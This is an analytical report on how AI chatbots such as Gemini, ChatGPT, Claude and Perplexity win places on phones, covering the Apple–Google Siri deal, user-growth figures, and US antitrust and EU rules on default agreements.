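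Samsung's deal with Google is a closer comparison for ChatGPT because it involves a chatbot. Peter Fitzgerald, a Google vice president, testified in the US search case in April 2025 that Google had been paying Samsung since January to preinstall the Gemini app. Google paid a fixed monthly amount for each device, plus a share of any advertising revenue from the app, under a contract of at least two years. The total isn't public, though a government lawyer called it enormous.

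OpenAI got a named place on the iPhone without paying for it, but a much less prominent one than Google bought from Samsung.

### Google on Android and Samsung phones

Google has the strongest position on phones because it makes Android. In March 2025 it announced that Gemini would replace Google Assistant on most Android phones. Samsung had already made Gemini the assistant that opens when a Galaxy S25 owner holds down the side button. A week before the Apple announcement in January 2026, Samsung told Reuters it planned to double the number of its mobile devices with AI features, largely powered by Gemini, to 800 million that year.

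iPhone users still have to install the Gemini app themselves. Google's arrangement with Apple got more attention in 2026 than its arrangements with other phone makers, but it probably brings Gemini the fewest new users.

A preset place also doesn't guarantee that users will pay. Since 9 October 2026, free Gemini accounts have had access only to Flash-Lite, Google's lightest model, according to *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026). Google gave no reason for removing the two better models. Gemini 4 Argon, a stronger model released four days later, is available to consumers only on paid plans. Google may be short of computing power, or it may feel sure enough of its audience to start charging for better models.

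### OpenAI, and three companies with less of a foothold

OpenAI depends mainly on people installing its app, and it has been trying to make the app do more of what a phone does. At its developer conference in September 2026, it began letting other companies launch their own software inside ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). This makes OpenAI a little less dependent on phone makers. But on an iPhone the app still comes from Apple's store, and it can't search the owner's messages the way Siri AI can.

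OpenAI's planned hardware is a more ambitious attempt at the same thing. Kahn and Nolan compared it to Apple's "walled garden", where people stay because their devices and software work together, even if a competitor's AI is about as good. The plan may have reduced Apple's goodwill toward OpenAI. Gene Munster, the investor who expected ChatGPT's place in Siri to fade, said Apple's choice of Google had "a political part" and that Jony Ive's move to OpenAI "changed the tide". iDrop News quotes his remarks from the Financial Times. Munster was speaking as an outsider, but his opinion fits Apple's later behaviour.

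Anthropic came close to supplying Siri's underlying model, and hidden code in Apple's software could let Claude answer inside Siri, but nobody has reported a phone maker presetting Claude for its customers. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) cites an estimate by the app research firm Sensor Tower that Claude had 245 million monthly users by the end of May 2026. A chatbot can evidently reach a very large audience without being built into phones. Some of Claude's users presumably came to it through work, though, and that route matters less for a product aimed at casual users.

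Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, is much smaller than the other companies and has tried hardest to get onto phones through their makers. In April 2025 Motorola agreed to preload Perplexity's app on new Razr phones. Dmitry Shevelenko, Perplexity's chief business officer, testified that month that Motorola couldn't make Perplexity the default assistant because of its contract with Google. In February 2026 Samsung said it would build Perplexity into the Galaxy S26, where people can activate it by saying "Hey Plex". Neither deal's price is public. Samsung also kept Gemini, so its phones offer at least two outside assistants by name, while Apple's Siri offers one.

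xAI's Grok reaches phones through its own app and through X. It hasn't appeared in Siri since Musk's companies settled with Apple.

### What the Apple deal changed in this contest

Most of these moves were under way before Apple chose Google. Google was paying Samsung a year earlier. OpenAI bought Ive's company in May 2025, and in June Bloomberg reported that Samsung and Perplexity were close to a deal. Apple's interest in opening Siri to other chatbots goes back to 2024.

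The deal's most plausible effect was on ChatGPT's role in Siri, because without Google's help Apple might have kept offering ChatGPT for another year or more. No other phone maker has publicly cited Apple's endorsement as a reason for choosing Google, though Google could in principle use it to win them over. The biggest Android maker was already a Google customer.

### ChatGPT and Gemini users before and after the deal

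In January, Kahn and Nolan expected that OpenAI might find it harder to add users. OpenAI and Google both publish user figures, but they count differently. OpenAI counts the people who use ChatGPT in a week, on any plan from free to corporate, according to Newsio's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025). Google counts the people who use the Gemini app in a month. 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025) interprets this as covering only the standalone app, on phones and the web, and not the Gemini features in Google's other products.

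A monthly count usually includes more people than a weekly one. Someone who opens a chatbot only on 3 June counts as a user for the whole of June, but for only one of its weeks. ChatGPT's lead is therefore bigger than the figures below suggest.

| Date | ChatGPT, weekly users on all plans | Gemini app, monthly users |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 500 million | 350 million |
| August 2025 | 700 million | |
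| October 2025 | More than 800 million | More than 650 million |
| End of 2025 | | More than 750 million |
| *January 2026: Apple and Google announce their deal* | | |
| Late February 2026 | About 900 million | |
| July 2026 | More than 1 billion "active users" | 950 million |
| August 2026 | | More than 1 billion |
| *14 September 2026: Apple releases Siri AI* | | |
| Late September 2026 | 1.2 billion | |
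| Late October 2026 | | More than 1 billion |
| Early December 2026 | More than 1.2 billion | |

Sam Altman gave the last ChatGPT user figure before the deal at OpenAI's conference in October 2025, as WERSM reported. The July 2026 figure is less precise than the others because OpenAI said only that its models reached more than a billion active users, without specifying a period, in a blog post quoted by CTV News. The latest figure comes from a press briefing that Bloomberg covered and DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* summarised on 3 December.

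ChatGPT and the Gemini app grew at nearly the same rate in the year that included the Apple deal, according to the companies' own figures. ChatGPT's weekly audience grew by about 50% between October 2025 and late September 2026. The Gemini app grew by about 54% in the year to October 2026, by Rijo's calculation.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that ChatGPT had more than four times as many users as a year earlier. The table shows that it gained about 50 million weekly users a month from then until October, but only about 20 million a month from October to late February. The slowdown had already begun by the time of Apple's announcement, since Kahn and Nolan mentioned reports of it the next day.

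OpenAI had also hoped to reach a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI hit its billion-user goal, just seven months late* (2026). It was still about 100 million short two months after that deadline, so it had missed the target before Apple and Google announced their deal.

The number of paying users matters more to OpenAI's income. ChatGPT had more than 50 million consumer subscribers in February 2026, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026), and more than 100 million paying users by December. The later figure may include business users, of whom OpenAI counted another nine million in February. The number of paying users grew by about 70% if it does, and doubled if it doesn't. About 8% of ChatGPT's weekly users now pay, compared with the 5% that Benedict Evans cited in January. There is no sign yet of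 subscribers leaving for a free Siri.

OpenAI said in August 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT more than 3 billion messages a day, a figure that helps with the dispute in Texas. That is about four messages a day for each weekly user, well above the one per user assumed earlier for comparing Siri's traffic with ChatGPT's. Even the highest of the hypothetical figures for Siri, 90 million requests a day, would equal only 3% of 3 billion.

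### ChatGPT's falling share

ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in early 2026, according to data from the app tracker Apptopia cited in *ChatGPT's market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap* (Nolan, 2026). The article appeared on 5 February, less than four weeks after Apple announced the Gemini deal, so nearly all of the fall must have happened before the announcement.

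Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's worldwide share at 46.4% at the end of May 2026, with Gemini at 27.7% and Claude at 10.3%. These percentages appear to be each assistant's monthly users divided by the sum for all assistants, about 2.4 billion. If so, a person who uses both ChatGPT and Gemini counts twice, and ChatGPT's share can fall even if it loses no users. That May, Sensor Tower also estimated that ChatGPT had reached a billion monthly users faster than any other app, according to Gulf News' *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* (2026).

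Sensor Tower measures all the chatbots in the same way, which makes its figures easier to compare. It put ChatGPT at more than 1.1 billion monthly users and Gemini at 662 million, a much wider gap than the companies' own figures suggest. Google had reported more than 750 million Gemini users for the end of 2025, so either Sensor Tower misses people whom Google counts, or Google counts more kinds of use.

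The audience research firm Comscore measured how many requests people send, which is closer to what Siri might take away. According to its figures in Rijo's article, ChatGPT's share of the prompts Americans sent to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June. Gemini's share rose from 17% to 30%, and the other five together rose from 13% to 20%. Comscore didn't disclose its panel size or margin of error, but chance would be an unlikely explanation for a 20-point drop in five months if the panel was reasonably large.

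This is the best evidence that OpenAI did badly against its competitors in 2026. The fall happened in the months after the Apple deal, but people using the new Siri can't have caused it, because Apple hadn't released it yet.

### Why these figures can't measure the deal

Until 14 September, the deal could affect the number of ChatGPT users only through publicity. For example, someone might have read in January that Apple preferred Gemini and decided to try Google's app. That probably happened, but nobody has separated its effect from the effects of Google's promotion and better models.

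The figures have another limitation after the release, because Siri AI doesn't carry Gemini's name and the questions it answers add nothing to the Gemini app's user count. If an iPhone owner switched entirely from ChatGPT to Siri, OpenAI would lose a user and Google's published number wouldn't change. Growth in the Gemini app, the figure people quote most, therefore doesn't measure the deal's effect. EconoTimes' *Google Says Its Gemini App Passed One Billion Monthly Users* (2026) dates the one-billion mark to 11 August, a month before anyone outside Apple's test programmes had Siri AI.

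OpenAI has given two figures for ChatGPT's weekly users since Siri AI's release, 1.2 billion in late September and "more than 1.2 billion" in early December. These figures could hide a small loss of users to Siri AI, because OpenAI is evidently rounding to the nearest 100 million. Siri AI was also available at first only in English, on recent devices, and not on iPhones in the EU. If 100 million people had tried it by December and one in ten of them had stopped using ChatGPT, OpenAI would have lost 10 million weekly users, less than 1% of its total and too few to see in a rounded figure. The 100 million and the one in ten are both guesses, and the second seems high to me only if most people keep both apps.

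Apple didn't release Siri AI everywhere at once, so a researcher could test its effect on ChatGPT by comparing how often iPhone owners in Britain and Ireland used ChatGPT before and after September. Most people in both countries speak English, but only those in Britain could get the new Siri on their phones. If use fell in Britain but not in Ireland, Siri AI would be the most likely reason. OpenAI must have the data for this comparison, and app trackers could attempt a rougher version, but nobody has published one.

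### What a US court forbids Google to do with Gemini

The search case limits how Google can buy places for Gemini on phones. Judge Amit Mehta issued his remedies decision on 2 September 2025 and the final judgment that December. Mondaq describes the result as a six-year framework.

The September decision covers chatbots because Mehta didn't want Google to repeat with Gemini what it had done with search. The US Department of Justice summarised the decision as a ban on exclusive contracts for distributing Search, Chrome, Google Assistant and the Gemini app. Google may still pay to be a default, but only if the payment doesn't depend on exclusivity and the agreement lasts a year or less, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief*.

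The US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025) sets out the limits on Google's AI products in the United States in more detail:

- Google can't make a phone maker take Gemini in order to get the Google Play app store or any other Google app.
- It can't pay a phone maker or carrier, or license its apps to one, on condition that it keeps other companies' AI products off its phones.
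- It can't make payment for Gemini on one device depend on where the phone maker puts Gemini, Search or Chrome on another.
- An agreement that requires or pays for the placement or use of a Google AI product must end within a year.

The rule about competing AI products should help with problems like Perplexity's at Motorola. The one-year limit also prevents Google from keeping a two-year contract like the Samsung one Fitzgerald described, at least for phones sold in the US. Bloomberg's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) said annual renegotiation would give other companies, particularly AI companies, a chance to compete for the best places.

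If Google pays Apple to make Gemini the default AI product in Siri, Safari or Spotlight, the judgment also bars Google from requiring Apple to do the same in its other features or on its other devices. The contract must expire after a year and must "expressly permit Apple to promote" competing AI products. This is useful protection for OpenAI, because Google could pay for Gemini to become the chatbot that Siri calls by default but couldn't pay Apple to remove ChatGPT.

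### Does the judgment cover the Apple deal?

The agreement announced in January 2026 probably falls outside these limits, though the question isn't settled. Apple is paying Google, so Google isn't buying a place on the iPhone. Apple also doesn't present Siri AI as a Google product, and the deal reportedly doesn't cover the Gemini app.

It is unclear from the wording of the one-year rule whether it limits Apple's Gemini deal. The rule covers agreements that require the "use" or "license" of a Google AI product, as well as agreements about where the product appears. Apple and Google have said that their collaboration is "multi-year" and that Apple's next models will be based on Gemini. If a Gemini model made for Apple counts as a Google AI product, and the contract requires Apple to use it, the length of the contract could break the rule.

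The companies could avoid this by signing a new contract every year, or by leaving Apple free to stop using Gemini at any time. They may have done either, since they signed about a month after the final judgment, which their lawyers must have read closely. Nobody has reported a Justice Department challenge to the deal or a ruling on it from Mehta.

### Search data, and the appeals

The judgment could also help OpenAI directly. Google must give qualifying competitors some of the data behind its search index at marginal cost, and they may use it in AI products as well as search engines. Google must also license its search results to them for five years. They can use those results for up to 40% of their US queries in the first year, and the limit then falls so that they build their own search systems. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, testified in 2025 that OpenAI had asked Google for access to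 its search results and Google had refused. Better search data would improve ChatGPT's answers about current events wherever people use it, which may be worth more to OpenAI than a menu item in Siri.

All of this could change on appeal. In July 2026 the government asked the appeals court in Washington to overturn the part of the ruling that lets Google keep sharing search revenue with Apple. In October the states in the case asked for a ban on Google paying to be the default search engine. Otherwise, they argued, Google would be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with money from its past misconduct, as quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the entire monopoly verdict, according to MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026). Both sides asked for a hearing as soon as 9 December 2026,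 Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported.

A ban on default payments would cost Apple about $20 billion a year, far more than the $1 billion it would still owe Google for Gemini. Apple would then have a strong reason to seek income from AI companies, perhaps by selling them the kind of placement OpenAI got for free. If Google won instead, it could again offer phone makers search, the app store and Gemini as a single package, making it harder for ChatGPT to get a preset place on Android phones.

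Mehta wrote that he was "prepared to revisit a payment ban" if his remedies didn't restore competition, as quoted in Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

### Assistants under Europe's Digital Markets Act

The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which sets rules for very large technology platforms, could apply to Siri itself, because virtual assistants are one of the ten kinds of service it covers. But the rules apply to a service only after the European Commission has designated it, and Constantin reported that the Commission had never designated an assistant as of September 2026.

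In March 2026, European broadcasters asked the European Commission to designate smart television systems and assistants, including Siri, because these increasingly determine what people watch. The law normally applies to services above certain user numbers, but the Commission can also designate a smaller service because of its importance, as it did with the iPad's operating system. The broadcasters asked it to use that power again.

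In a review published on 28 April, the Commission found the law "well-suited" to the rise of AI and saw no need to amend it. The law already lists virtual assistants, so the Commission could still designate Siri without amending it. Apple would then have to let people easily change settings in Siri that steer them to Apple's own services, which might help ChatGPT and its competitors.

The Commission has been more active on operating systems, and has already designated both Android and iOS. In January 2026 it opened proceedings to specify how Google must give other companies' AI services access to the Android features that Gemini uses. If it required the same of Apple, ChatGPT could get some of the phone access that makes Siri AI useful. That would help OpenAI more than another button for sending questions to ChatGPT.
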